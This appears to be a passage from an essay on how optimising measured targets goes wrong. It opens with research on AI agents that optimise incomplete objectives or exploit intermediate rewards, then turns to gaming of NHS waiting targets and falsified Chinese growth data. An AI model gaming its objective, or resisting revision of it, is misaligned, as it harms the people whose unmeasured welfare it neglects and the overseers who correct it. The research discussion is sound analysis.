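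If the system settles at a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a counted attribute. This would raise the objective, so the state would not be final.

This outcome need not be bad, because the minimum may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore look for conditions under which the losses outweigh the gains. They assume that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if benefits and costs add up across attributes, each attribute brings less extra benefit relative to its cost as it grows, and costs never become negligible. They prove that maximising the objective eventually pushes wellbeing below any given level, however low, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far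 enough. The result holds for any incomplete objective of this kind and any method of optimisation. They also prove that, without the assumption about extremes, some incomplete objectives do not lead to this outcome.

One example is a system that recommends content online. Its users' total benefit is the sum of four amounts: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The squares of these amounts cannot add up to more than 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. If the total started at 17, maximising these two could raise it at first, by putting poorly used resources into revenue and engagement quality, before leaving users worse off than they were at the start. The loss is limited here because the neglected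 attributes cannot fall below zero, and it could be unlimited only if attributes could get arbitrarily bad.

The theorem requires that the objective give the omitted attributes no weight, so how far it applies to life satisfaction depends on what affects people's answers. Residents' health and friendships affect their answers, so a government that maximised life satisfaction would not let these fall to their minimum, although it might provide too little of one and too much of another. The welfare of foreigners, future generations and residents outside the sampling frame may have almost no effect on the score. Their welfare is then much like an omitted attribute, and a government with no other constraints would take resources from these groups as long as this raised the score even slightly.

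A small positive weight does not guarantee a small loss, either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that is meant to reach a final goal but can do so only occasionally. If the agent also receives a twentieth of the goal's reward for each moment it spends at an intermediate step, it can earn more by staying at that step forever. Similarly, an employment agency might keep people in training instead of helping them find jobs if its index gave some credit for each month they spent in training.

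Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two ways to avoid the loss. The first is for the system to keep every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. They consider this hard, because there may be many omitted attributes and nobody may know all of them. The second is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals, so that it always covers the attributes that would bring the most benefit for the resources they use. They prove that this improves people's lives as long as some attributes still bring more benefit per unit of resources than others, and the system wastes nothing and does not change the world too quickly between revisions.

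In the town, the council would revise the target by rewarding work on flood defences once the official had neglected them so much that another hour on them was worth more than another hour on services. The council would have to notice the neglect before a flood and find a way to measure the work. It would also have to stop the official from blocking the change, since someone who has become good at raising the old score will usually prefer to keep it.

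## Waiting-time targets in the English National Health Service

English hospitals and ambulance services provide some of the best evidence of what public employees do when their jobs depend on one measured part of their work. In the 2000s the government judged these services largely on how long patients waited. Reported waits fell sharply, but researchers disagree about how much of the fall was real and what else suffered. There is a similar dispute about the more recent fall in the waiting list.

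### Star ratings and managers' jobs

The National Health Service (NHS) provides most health care in Britain, free to patients and paid for from taxes. In 2000, after widespread complaints about long waits for non-emergency treatment, the government announced a series of limits on waiting times in England. By the end of March 2001, nobody was to wait more than 18 months for admission to hospital, and this limit fell in steps to six months in December 2005. Hospitals also had to deal with emergency patients within four hours, and ambulances had to reach 75 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes.

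From 2001 the government also published annual star ratings of NHS trusts, organisations that run services such as hospitals or ambulances. Each trust received a single score based on about 50 targets and indicators, including a small set of key targets (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *What's Measured Is What Matters*). Trusts with the top rating of three stars gained more freedom to run themselves. Those that failed their key targets got no stars, and their chief executives risked losing their jobs.

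Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, describe how much the star ratings mattered. The health secretary called the first 12 hospitals to get no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Nurses at one hospital with no stars asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they were in uniform.

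Publicity may have an effect even without a threat to jobs. Bevan and Hamblin cite an experiment in which researchers published a quality report on 24 hospitals in Wisconsin, gave a second group private reports and gave a third group none. The hospitals with public reports made significantly greater efforts to improve. They did not expect to lose patients, and later data showed they had not, but managers of poor performers worried about their hospitals' reputations. A published league table of towns' life satisfaction might therefore put pressure on mayors even if no money depended on it.

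England reported large improvements in waiting times. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. In March 2003 almost nobody on the waiting list in England had waited more than 12 months for admission, compared with 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

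### What a met target can conceal

Bevan and Hood call the English regime "targets and terror" and compare it with the production targets of Soviet factories. They argue that it rested on the assumptions that the measured part of a service could represent the whole and that gaming would stay rare enough not to matter.

The first assumption is hard to meet because few health indicators measure performance well. Most are what Bevan and Hood, borrowing a phrase, call "tin openers". A high death rate, for example, is a reason to investigate a hospital but does not by itself show that the hospital is bad. Some important aspects of performance have no usable data. One study found no relationship between hospitals' star ratings and the clinical quality of their adult critical care.

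Whether the second assumption holds depends on the people who run the services. Some managers report their own failures, and others at least do not hide them. A third group shares the government's goals but will game a target when they have a reason and an opportunity. A few people have different goals and falsify data to conceal what they are doing. Bevan and Hood worry most that targets turn honest managers into gamers, as they see less scrupulous colleagues report better numbers and keep their jobs.

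They describe three kinds of gaming that were common in the Soviet Union:

- **Ratchet effects.** If next year's target depends on this year's result, managers have a reason to hold back. A Soviet factory director might exceed the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25.
- **Threshold effects.** Services crowd towards the target, and those that were doing better can let their performance slip without penalty.
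- **Output distortions.** Managers reach the target at the expense of something important that it does not measure.

The English limits on hospital waits partly avoided the first problem, because the government announced the schedule years ahead and did not give a hospital a harder target for doing well.

Bevan and Hood argue that when a trust reports that it has met a target, the government cannot tell which of four things has happened. The first example below is hypothetical, and the others come from their evidence.

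| What happened | Example |
|---|---|
| Performance is good everywhere | A hospital treats patients sooner and its other care is as good as before |
| Measured work improved at the expense of unmeasured work | An eye department saw new patients on time by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments |
| The figure is accurate, but staff defeated its purpose | Patients waited in ambulances outside a hospital until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours |
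| The trust missed the target and altered the data | Ambulance staff changed response times to less than eight minutes |

Incident forms showed that 25 of the eye department's patients lost vision over two years because of the delays, and this is probably an underestimate. The case fits the multitask model closely, since new and follow-up appointments competed for the same doctors and only new ones counted towards the target.

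Bevan and Hood could not establish how common gaming was because nobody systematically audited the data. Partial checks found it in 7 to 33 per cent of trusts. The lower figure comes from spot checks at 41 trusts, three of which had deliberately misreported waiting lists. Other responses were harder to classify. Hospitals brought in extra staff for the week when the government measured emergency waits, which helped the patients who came then but not those who came later.

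Patient surveys provide a useful independent check on hospitals' records. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96 per cent of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of surveyed patients said that they had. Patients may misremember how long they waited, so the gap does not measure falsification. Patients also reported an improvement, as the survey figure had risen from 69 per cent two years earlier.

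### The eight-minute ambulance target

The ambulance target had a medical rationale. In a Scottish study of cardiac arrests that ambulances reached within 14 minutes, 6 per cent of patients survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that reaching all of them within eight minutes, or within five, would have raised survival to between 8 and 10 per cent. England and Wales set the target for 2001, and Northern Ireland and Scotland adopted it later, but only England tied it to star ratings.

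Bevan and Hamblin use this difference to judge whether the ratings had an effect. In 2000–01, before the ratings covered ambulances, three of 32 English trusts met the target. By 2004–05, 26 of 31 did, and the lowest figure for any trust had risen from 42 to 68 per cent. Wales never reached 75 per cent, and its government responded by lowering the target to 65 and then 60 per cent. Scotland stayed below 60 per cent, and Northern Ireland managed 51 per cent in 2005–06. The Welsh service spent more per person than rural English services and still performed worse, so money does not explain the gap between Wales and England.

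The English improvement was largely confined to the urgent calls covered by the eight-minute target. Less urgent calls had no such target, and the number of trusts reaching 75 per cent of them within eight minutes stayed at one throughout. These calls had a looser limit of 14 or 19 minutes, which carried less weight in the ratings. The number of trusts that met it for 95 per cent of calls fell from 18 in 2001–02 to seven in 2004–05. Effort diversion would produce this pattern, although other pressures on the service may have contributed.

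Some of the reported improvement was false. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the NHS inspectorate, plotted how many urgent calls each trust had answered at each response time. If the times were recorded accurately, the numbers should decline fairly smoothly, because nothing about an ambulance's journey changes at exactly eight minutes. Some trusts instead had a spike just before eight minutes and a sudden drop just after it. The inspectors fitted a trend to the calls between seven and eight minutes and used it to predict the number in the next minute, to test whether the drop was larger than chance would produce. They found that staff had "corrected" times in about a third of trusts. One trust had a spike at every whole minute, but this was because its staff rounded times they entered by hand.

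The inspectors estimated that the corrections improved a trust's figure by at most 6 per cent, whereas reported performance had risen by up to 20 per cent since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that most of the improvement was real. This is persuasive for the corrected times, but the estimate does not cover other ways trusts could improve their figures. Trusts had discretion over which calls to classify as most urgent, and the share they classified this way ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. They also started timing responses at different points. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues reclassified calls according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time, though the inspectors found firm evidence of this only once.

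The practice continued after it was detected. The inspectorate identified the ambulance service in Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders. Up to three years later, after at least two changes of leadership, auditors found that its control room had altered the times of nearly 600 of the most urgent calls.

Bevan and Hamblin argue that if nobody has a reason to game a measure, people probably don't take it seriously enough to improve, so they don't think the answer is to make targets harmless. They would have added a measure of survival, such as how often a patient's heart starts beating again after a cardiac arrest. If response times improved but survival did not, the government would have reason to check the times more closely.

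### Hospital waits in England and Scotland

*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) provides the most favourable evidence for the targets. The same government set health policy for England and Scotland until 1999, when Scotland gained control of its own health service. Scotland did not adopt the English target regime. The paper compares how waits changed in the two countries between 1997–98 and 2003–04, leaving out the transition year of 1999–2000. If waits in both countries would have followed the same trend without the targets, the difference between the two changes is the effect of the targets.

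| Point in the distribution of waits | Estimated effect of the targets |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.9 days longer |
| 25th percentile | 1.1 days longer |
| Median | No significant change |
| 75th percentile | 11 days shorter |
| 90th percentile | 55 days shorter |
| Mean | 13 days shorter |

The targets were meant to reduce the longest waits, and those waits fell by far the most. The 90th percentile wait in England was about 270 days before the policy, so a reduction of 55 days is about a fifth. Patients with short waits lost about a day.

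Part of the estimated effect comes from waits getting longer in Scotland. The model's coefficients imply that the 90th percentile wait rose by about 34 days there and fell by about 21 days in England. If something specific to Scotland caused the rise, the comparison exaggerates what the targets achieved. Propper and colleagues point out that waits followed similar trends in Wales and Northern Ireland, which makes it more likely that English waits would also have grown without the targets.

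The researchers also looked for the harms critics had predicted. English hospitals admitted 11 per cent more non-emergency patients than expected from the comparison with Scotland, so they did not shorten waits by treating fewer people. They did not discharge these patients sooner or admit fewer emergencies. The researchers found no evidence that hospitals made urgent patients wait while they treated people whose waits were about to exceed the limit. Death rates did not worsen, and on some measures they improved.

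The researchers did find some manipulation of the lists. A hospital could suspend patients who were not ready for treatment, which stopped their wait from counting, or remove patients from the list altogether. Scotland had no comparable data, so the researchers compared English hospitals by how many of their patients were about to exceed the limit, and concluded that managers had used both methods. This manipulation does not undermine the main result much. The researchers measured a treated patient's wait from the decision to admit until admission, so a suspension would not shorten it. Patients who never received treatment would be missing from the measure, but removals alone could not explain why hospitals treated more people.

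Propper and colleagues conclude from the death rates that the suspensions and removals did not harm patients' health. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because people who wait longer for a new hip or lose some eyesight do not usually die of it. The eye department's cancelled appointments would not have shown up in any of these measures. Bevan and Hood's cases show that targets sometimes did serious harm, while the comparison with Scotland suggests that such harm was not widespread enough to worsen the average on the available measures.

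The results may have been good because staff and the public already agreed that waits were too long. Propper and colleagues cite Friedman and Kelman's argument that a prominent target can become a mission that unites employees. In the multitask model, such a target may both redirect people's effort and make them more willing to work.

### Patients who leave the list unreported

The NHS in England still has a target that 92 per cent of patients should start non-emergency treatment within 18 weeks of referral, but it has not met it for about a decade. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to meet it by 2029, and the waiting list has since shortened. Critics say part of the reduction comes from hospitals taking people off the list without treating them.

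The argument is about "unreported removals". The list counts pathways, each of which runs from a referral to the start of treatment, and one person can be on several. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* explains that nobody counts these removals directly. Statisticians calculate them as whatever is needed to make the other figures add up:

unreported removals = list at start + new pathways − completed pathways − list at end

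If a list starts the month at 100, gains 20 pathways and completes 17, it should end at 103. If it ends at 100, there were three unreported removals.

Some of these patients have been treated, but the hospital recorded it too late for the monthly return. Others missed their first appointment or were on the list twice. Hospitals find many such cases through validation, checking whether everyone on the list should be there. NHS England knows the reason for only a small subset of unreported removals. In 2025, 49 per cent of the patients in that subset had started treatment. At least 73 per cent of all unreported removals involved some hospital activity, which could be just an outpatient appointment.

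A completed pathway does not always mean treatment either, because a pathway can also end when a doctor decides against treatment or the patient declines it or dies. According to NHS England, 50 per cent of completed pathways ended with the patient starting treatment, almost the same share as among unreported removals with a known reason. The official categories therefore do not separate treated patients from untreated ones, although politicians on both sides often use them as if they did.

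Payments for validation sharpened the dispute. Andrew (2026), the Conservative health spokesman, compiled ministers' answers about them in an annex to a letter to the statistics regulator. The government paid £33 for each additional "clock stop", the recorded end of a wait, above an agreed baseline. A clock stop can also be reported as a completed pathway, so the payment was not strictly per unreported removal. Payments came to £32.5 million in 2025–26, enough for about 986,000 clock stops at £33 each. The health department says it does not hold figures for how many pathways validation removed, but it estimated that a validation drive between April and June 2025 led to about 250,000 more removals than in the same period a year earlier.

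Removing people who no longer need treatment gives hospitals a more accurate list, but a hospital gets the same £33 if it removes someone by mistake. National guidance requires a clinician to agree before a hospital sends a patient back to the referring doctor, and requires letters to the patient and the family doctor. The government has not published figures on how often hospitals follow these rules or how many removed patients later return to the list.

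Critics focus particularly on March 2026, the deadline for an interim 18-week target. Luke Evans, another Conservative health spokesman, asked in Parliament how many patients had left the list that month without treatment, and the minister did not have the number to hand. Evans (2026) later wrote of an "unprecedented spike" in removals and suggested that the spike and a one-off burst of funding might explain much of the improvement. A jump at a deadline is suspicious for the same reason as a spike at eight minutes, but it could also come from hospitals clearing out outdated entries before the deadline. To tell the difference, someone would have to trace the removed patients and find out how many still needed care.

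### One set of removals, many percentages

Estimates of how much removals matter differ mainly because people compare removals with different things. In *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, an analysis for the QualityWatch programme, Watson and Fisher (2025) start from the flows on and off the list. In May 2025 hospitals completed 86 pathways for every 100 new referrals, so the list would have grown unless at least 14 others had left it some other way. Unreported removals averaged about 245,000 a month over the two years to March 2025, while the whole list fell by only about 30,000 between April and May 2025. Watson and Fisher conclude that reported care alone cannot explain the fall.

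This is correct, but the implied comparison is with a list that has no unreported removals, and there have always been some. In early 2026, Sky News instead looked at what had changed under the new government, and counted 4.6 million unreported removals in Labour's first 18 months, up from 4.3 million in the previous 18. It attributed 17 per cent of the list's change from growing to shrinking to this increase, and the rest to more clinical activity. Yet it also calculated that the list would have fallen by only 110,000 instead of 330,000 if unreported removals had stayed the same, so the increase accounts for two thirds of the fall.

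Both can be true because hospitals were also receiving more referrals. Most of the additional care offset these referrals, so a fairly small rise in removals had a large effect on the net change in the list. The 17 per cent is probably the extra removals as a share of all the extra pathways that left the list, before subtracting the additional referrals.

The government's own figures give a similar result. Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists* describes its response to a report in The Times that removals explained a fall of 86,000 in the list. A spokesperson replied that direct care accounted for more than 85 per cent of departures. The department added that hospitals were completing 55,000 more pathways a month than before, while removals through validation had risen by only 13,500. Removals therefore made up about 20 per cent of the increase in departures.

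| Comparison | Share due to unreported removals |
|---|---|
| All removals with all departures from the list, April to November 2025 | 14% |
| Extra removals with all extra departures, Sky News | 17% |
| Extra removals with all extra departures, government | 20% |
| Extra removals with the swing from a rise of 400,000 to a fall of 330,000 | about 30% |
| Extra removals with the fall of 330,000 | 67% |
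| All removals with the fall in the list | More than 100% |

NHS England's head of statistics told Sky News that unreported removals had been around 15 per cent of departures "for decades" and were lower than before the pandemic. NHS England's series goes back only to October 2015, too short to check the first claim, but it does show a fall from an average of 17 per cent before the pandemic to 14 per cent since 2021. However, *NHS waiting lists*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, reports a 13 per cent increase in unreported removals since the validation drive began in April 2025.

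Unreported removals as a share of all departures are a poor test of whether the payments had an effect, because so many pathways leave the list for other reasons. Between April and November 2025 there were about 259,000 unreported removals a month, or 14.3 per cent of departures. A 10 per cent increase in these removals would raise the share only to 15.5 per cent, but would take another 26,000 pathways off the list each month, nearly as many as the list's entire fall between April and May. Recalculating the list with removals held at their earlier level, as Sky News did, gives a better idea of their effect on the headline figure. It still does not show how many of the extra removals were mistakes.

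### The regulator's response and the latest figures

Andrew's annex lists 26 attempts by MPs to get information about removals, and he considers only four fully answered. He asked the regulator whether the published statistics gave a clear enough picture. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2026) replied that they did so "only partially". The statistics do not clearly distinguish patients who had treatment from those who left the list without it, or show whether anyone later returned.

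The regulator did not accuse anyone of manipulation. Its review in March 2026 had found that the statistics still met the official code of practice, and the regulator credited NHS England with publishing a monthly series of unreported removals since then. It wanted NHS England and the health department to publish more about why pathways end, and expected a public update by August 2026. It noted that the statistics were designed to monitor the 18-week standard. People now also want to know why the list is changing, and a count of pathways does not show this.

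Hospitals are still far from meeting the 18-week target, whatever they have gained from removals. About 65 per cent of waits were under 18 weeks in October 2026 (Kirby, 2026, *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target*). The Health Foundation, a think tank, projects that on recent trends it will take 35 weeks to treat 92 per cent of patients by 2029. NHS England announced a further improvement on 12 November, but *Latest NHS England PR spin misfires as resources fall short of demand* (Lister, 2026) describes it as very small.

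### How much applies to life satisfaction

Hospital managers knew they could shorten waits by operating on more people. A local official with a life satisfaction target has fewer reliable ways to reach it, and the effects may take years to appear. Gaming would be more tempting for the official than it was for hospital managers, who could at least make real improvements within the year. The success that Propper and colleagues found is therefore weaker evidence for a life satisfaction target than for a target such as shorter waits for mental health treatment.

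Falsification would also be harder to spot in life satisfaction data. Inspectors could recognise altered ambulance times because they had times to the second and knew roughly what a distribution of unaltered times looked like. Life satisfaction answers come in whole numbers. If a government set a target for the share of people who answer 7 or more, an unusual number of 7s might mean that officials had interfered, that services had concentrated on people who would otherwise have said 6, or that respondents tend to favour the number 7.

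Patient surveys provided a check on hospital records because patients reported their waits independently of the hospitals under pressure. A similar check on a wellbeing survey would have to use behaviour that life satisfaction normally predicts, such as whether couples separate. If reported satisfaction rose for several years and none of this behaviour changed, a statistician would have grounds to suspect that the rise was not real, though not proof.

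## Growth targets, promotion and falsified economic data in China

China has rewarded officials for economic growth on a far larger scale than any government has yet rewarded them for life satisfaction. GDP measures output, not wellbeing, but the Chinese case is unusually informative because the pressure on officials has lasted for decades and researchers can check the reported figures against tax receipts, electricity use and satellite images.

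### How targets pass down the hierarchy

China has five levels of government: the centre, provinces, cities, counties and townships. Higher authorities appoint the leaders at every level below the centre. Each year the central government sets a national growth target, and every lower level negotiates with the one above it before announcing its own target.

Growth targets get higher at each lower level of government. Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *Taming Cycles*, found that before 2010 the average provincial target was about 2 percentage points above the national one, and the average city target another 2 points above that. When the national target was 8 per cent, the average city target was about 12 per cent. A governor who sets a higher target than Beijing expects has a margin if growth falls short, and also puts pressure on the cities in the province.

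Local leaders raised their targets quickly in booms and lowered them slowly in slowdowns. Because they were competing with one another for promotion, they had less reason than Soviet factory managers to hold back output to avoid a harder target. However, some commentators suspect that fast-growing provinces such as Guangdong under-report growth to keep some in reserve.

Before 2008, China's economy grew so fast that the national target hardly mattered. After 2010 growth slowed, and the reported national rate usually beat the target by less than half a percentage point. In 2014 and 2015 it fell short by 0.1 points, but the statistics bureau later revised both figures to match the targets.

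According to *What can we learn from China’s provincial-level GDP targets?*, the median provincial GDP growth target fell from 6 per cent in 2023 to 5 per cent in 2025. It remains 5 per cent for 2026, with only six of the 31 provincial-level governments aiming higher.

### Whether growth wins promotion

Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*, studied the careers of top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995. Leaders with better economic results were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. In 1998 the Communist Party wrote economic performance into its rules for evaluating local officials. The rules also mentioned living standards, but growth was much easier to compare between places.

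Later research disputes how much growth matters for the rank of senior officials. *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) examined rank within the Central Committee, a body of several hundred senior party members, and found no evidence that strong growth brought a higher rank at any party congress since the economic reforms began. Ties to top leaders, education and the revenue a province collected all substantially affected rank.

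The evidence that growth helps officials get promoted is stronger at lower levels of government, according to a review of this research in *Are Factions Self-Enforcing Contracts* (2016), although good results there do not always lead to promotion. Chen (2025), in *Growth at the Margin*, followed more than 1,600 city party secretaries. Each percentage point of growth above the target raised a secretary's probability of promotion by 9 to 10 per cent. Secretaries who met their targets were promoted about a year and a half sooner on average than those who did not.

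These findings are compatible if patrons decide who reaches the top while growth figures help determine promotions among the thousands of officials further down. They share a limitation, because studies that use official growth figures count a leader who inflates them as a good performer. The studies therefore show that reporting higher growth improves an official's chances of promotion, whether or not the growth is real, and that incentive is enough for a Goodhart effect.

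### Raising the figure on paper

Local statistical offices are formally branches of the National Bureau of Statistics. But *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Hsieh, Song and colleagues, 2019) explains that local governments pay for these offices and decide who gets promoted in them. Officials who want better figures therefore often have authority over the people who produce them.

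One way to falsify economic data is to overstate what firms produce. Caixin's *Five Regions Caught Telling Companies to Cook Their Books* (2018) reports cases that the national statistics bureau exposed. Since 2012, firms have bypassed the local statistical office by entering their figures directly into a national database. But local officials can still pressure a firm that needs their help to get land, loans or permits. The founder of the car maker Reading Motors publicly accused a county party secretary of pressing the company to falsify 4.68 billion yuan of output and sales.

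Firms may also adjust their accounts in less blatant ways. Chen, Cheng and colleagues found in *GDP growth and earnings management* that firms in provinces with lagging growth were more likely to inflate revenue, overproduce and delay recording losses on their assets.

Investment figures are easier to inflate than output figures. Local governments report investment project by project, nobody audits the reports, and there is no penalty for getting them wrong. An official in Heilongjiang province admitted that local investment figures were at least 20 per cent too high, an excess of nearly 100 billion yuan, according to Fortune (2015). Total reported investment should exceed the national statistics bureau's measure of net investment only by the amount spent on land and second-hand assets. By 2015 the difference had reached 38 per cent of GDP, far more than those two items could explain.

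Overstating investment makes a province's recorded spending exceed its output, so local statisticians balance the accounts by recording large net purchases from outside the province. Provinces cannot all be net buyers from one another, yet in 2016 their recorded trade balances added up to less than the national balance, by about 8 per cent of GDP.

Officials are also evaluated on growth in government revenue, which is not a component of GDP. *Just how far are China's local officials going* (Wei, 2026) describes how the southern city of Nanning inflated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan ($417 million) through circular payments. The city had originally given 15 plots of land to three state-owned companies for free. It then valued the plots at between 840,000 and 500 million yuan, and the companies paid the city fees for them. The finance department recorded the fees as revenue and returned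 the money as compensation for land. The city used one plot 18 times. Each round added to the revenue total without changing how much money the city or the companies had.

### Real spending to reach the target

An official can also meet a growth target by building infrastructure. Local governments keep a stock of projects that they can start in the middle of the year, and they may count part of a project's value towards GDP during construction. The resulting growth is real in the accounting sense, even if few people ever use what is built.

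Chang and colleagues estimate that a province increased its infrastructure investment by about 0.4 per cent of GDP for every percentage point that its growth fell below target. After 2010, a city with a one-point shortfall took on extra debt worth about 0.76 per cent of its GDP. They calculate that shortfalls between 2011 and 2019 added debt worth 14 per cent of GDP. The estimates compare places with the same actual growth but different targets, so some of the effect may come from ambitious leaders who set high targets and also like to build.

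Chang and colleagues also tested whether GDP growth still correlated with other signs of prosperity. The table gives the change in each indicator associated with one extra percentage point of provincial GDP growth.

| Indicator | 2002–2008 | 2011–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth of listed firms | 1.77 points | −0.07 points |
| Growth in retail sales | 0.90 points | 0.06 points |

Neither later figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. The link between city growth and productivity weakened in the same way. This resembles Goodhart's original observation about money, because a relationship that held while growth easily exceeded the targets disappeared once officials had to work to reach them.

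Falsified data could also have weakened these relationships. Chang and colleagues doubt that falsification alone could have kept growth so smooth for nearly a decade, because the central government checks local figures. Their estimates of debt and construction support this view, since so much borrowing is hard to explain if officials were only changing numbers. But the regressions cannot show how much of the breakdown came from waste and how much from false reports.

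### Recalculating GDP from tax receipts

Hsieh and colleagues tried to measure the falsification, first by comparing the sum of all provincial GDPs with the national figure. In the mid-1990s the sum was 4 to 6 per cent below the national figure. It overtook the national figure after 2003, a few years after the new evaluation rules, and has been about 5 per cent above it since the mid-2000s. When GDP is measured by production, the whole excess is in industry.

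The national bureau knows that local officials exaggerate, so it reduces their figures before publishing its own. The gap between the local and national figures is the size of that correction and does not mean that national GDP is wrong. Hsieh and colleagues asked whether the correction was large enough.

They used value-added tax (VAT), which firms pay on the difference between their sales and their purchases from other firms. For most industrial goods the rate was 17 per cent. A computer network compares buyers' and sellers' invoices, which makes evasion difficult. Local governments also have a reason not to exaggerate VAT receipts, because they must pass a large share on to the central government. If tax rates and evasion stay the same, VAT receipts should grow at the same rate as industrial output.

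Until 2007 receipts grew faster than reported output, which fits a period of improving tax collection. Then they fell behind. Between 2009 and 2016, industrial VAT receipts grew by about 5.3 per cent a year, 3.4 points less than official industrial output. Hsieh and colleagues replaced the official growth of industry with the growth of its VAT receipts:

adjusted GDP = official GDP − (official industrial output − industrial output implied by VAT)

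Industry makes up about a third of the economy, so this lowers GDP growth by about a third of 3.4 points, or 1.1 points a year. They then made the same correction for wholesale and retail trade, and finally adjusted construction. If output is lower than reported but consumption and foreign trade are accurate, investment must be lower too. Most construction counts as investment, so construction output must also be lower, which reduces GDP again. They solved for the level at which all the figures are consistent.

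| Estimate | Average growth, 2010–2016 | Below the official rate by |
|---|---|---|
| Official figure | 11.50% | – |
| Industry adjusted | 10.37% | 1.13 points |
| Trade also adjusted | 9.96% | 1.54 points |
| Construction also adjusted | 9.65% | 1.85 points |

These rates include inflation. An earlier draft by the same four economists (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) put the overstatement at 1.7 percentage points a year for 2008 to 2016. After removing inflation with the official price indices, they estimate that the accumulated overstatement made official GDP in 2016 about 13 per cent too high. They conclude that local exaggeration grew after 2008 while the national bureau's correction stayed about the same.

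### Objections and other checks

The main weakness is the assumption that VAT rules and compliance did not change in ways that affected receipts. In a comment published with the paper, the economist David Dollar pointed out that China reintroduced some VAT exemptions for exporters during the 2008 financial crisis, so exports could recover without producing more tax. Hsieh and colleagues used receipts before export rebates to avoid a related problem, but this does not help with goods that were never taxed.

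Dollar preferred the paper's second method, in which Hsieh and colleagues estimated how industrial output related to electricity use, rail freight, foreign trade, national tax revenue and night-time light in satellite images before 2008, then used that relationship to predict later output. Without the tax and light data, the estimated overstatement is only 0.62 points a year for 2010 to 2016.

The two methods' estimates differ mostly for 2010 and 2011, when the tax method shows growth overstated by 3.3 percentage points a year and the second method shows it understated by 0.4. For 2012 to 2016, they show overstatements of 1.3 and 1.0 points. Dollar concludes that an overstatement of about 1 point a year is the robust finding. This seems the safer figure, although the second method assumes that output figures from before 2008 are accurate, so it detects only the additional exaggeration since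 then.

Night lights provide only limited evidence on whether official growth figures are accurate. The satellite series ended in 2013, and a change of satellite in 2010 made it harder to compare years. Averaged over 2009 to 2013, the version of the model that includes lights gives almost exactly the official growth rate. Other researchers using satellite images reached conflicting results. Yingyao Hu and Jiaxiong Yao found roughly twice as much misreporting as Hsieh and colleagues did, while Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin argued that official growth may be too low. The economist Eswar Prasad also thought that GDP might be undercounted, because statisticians can easily miss small service businesses.

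After corruption investigations removed local leaders, Liaoning and Inner Mongolia admitted inflating their GDP and published figures about 22 and 11 per cent lower than those of the year before. Hsieh and colleagues had estimated from tax data that the two provinces overstated GDP by 9 and 15 per cent. Their method therefore identified provinces that had exaggerated but was less reliable about the amount. The new figures may also be too low because, as Wei Xiong noted in another published comment, new leaders may exaggerate their predecessors' fraud so that their province looks poorer and can ask the central government for more money.

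### Cities that just reach the target

Falsification and last-minute spending should both show up in the distribution of results, as altered ambulance times did at eight minutes. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets*, found that cities just met their growth targets about five times as often as they just missed them, and provinces about four times as often. The pattern was stronger for leaders without political connections to higher officials, perhaps because they depend more on their growth figures.

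Chen's later study found 1.5 to 2 times as many cities just above the target as a smooth distribution would predict. This effect is not necessarily much smaller than one reported as a ratio of cities just above the target to cities just below it. If 100 cities would normally fall on each side, and 67 move from just below to just above, there will be 167 above and 33 below. That is about five times as many above as below, but only 1.67 times the expected number above.

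To find out whether the crowding came from real production or falsified data, Chen examined manufacturing firms in cities that had narrowly met their targets. The firms' reported output and sales were unusually high, but so were their energy use and pollution, which are harder to fake than accounts (though Chinese officials have also tampered with air-pollution monitors). Chen estimates that over 80 per cent of the effect was real production.

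Even real production may not benefit anyone. The firms' stocks of unsold goods also rose, so some of the extra output sat in warehouses. Those goods still counted towards GDP growth, while people nearby got more pollution. Meeting a target honestly therefore seems less reassuring here than in English hospitals, where an extra operation usually helped a patient.

### Punishment and the cases of 2026

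The central government has exposed and punished false reporting many times. In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning admitted that cities and counties there had inflated their revenue by at least 20 per cent between 2011 and 2014. The governor said the officials responsible wanted to advance their careers, according to Fortune (2017). The following year, Binhai New Area, a district of Tianjin, cut its reported GDP by a third. In 2019 the national bureau publicised two cases in Yunnan province in which officials had falsified firms' figures, and promised "zero tolerance", as Xinhua reported in *China pledges zero tolerance for data fraud* (2019).

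In September 2024 China's legislature amended the Statistics Law. According to Xinhua's *China's statistics law amendments to prevent data fraud* (2024), the amendments aim to clarify responsibility for preventing and punishing fraud and to strengthen supervision. Analysts welcomed the proposal but traced the problem to how the party judges its officials. Dan Wang, an economist at Hang Seng Bank, told Lim (*Analysts have long complained about fuzzy statistics from China*, 2024) that local officials sometimes exaggerate growth because their evaluations and promotions depend on it.

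The party has also tried to change officials' attitudes through an education campaign on the "correct view of political performance". In June 2026 the campaign's organisers and the party's anti-corruption agency publicised three cases of officials who had falsified their achievements. Two involved Nanning's false revenue and hidden debt in Zhejiang province. In the third, officials in the city of Jiuquan described a landscaping project as flood and pollution control to obtain 56 million yuan from special government bonds.

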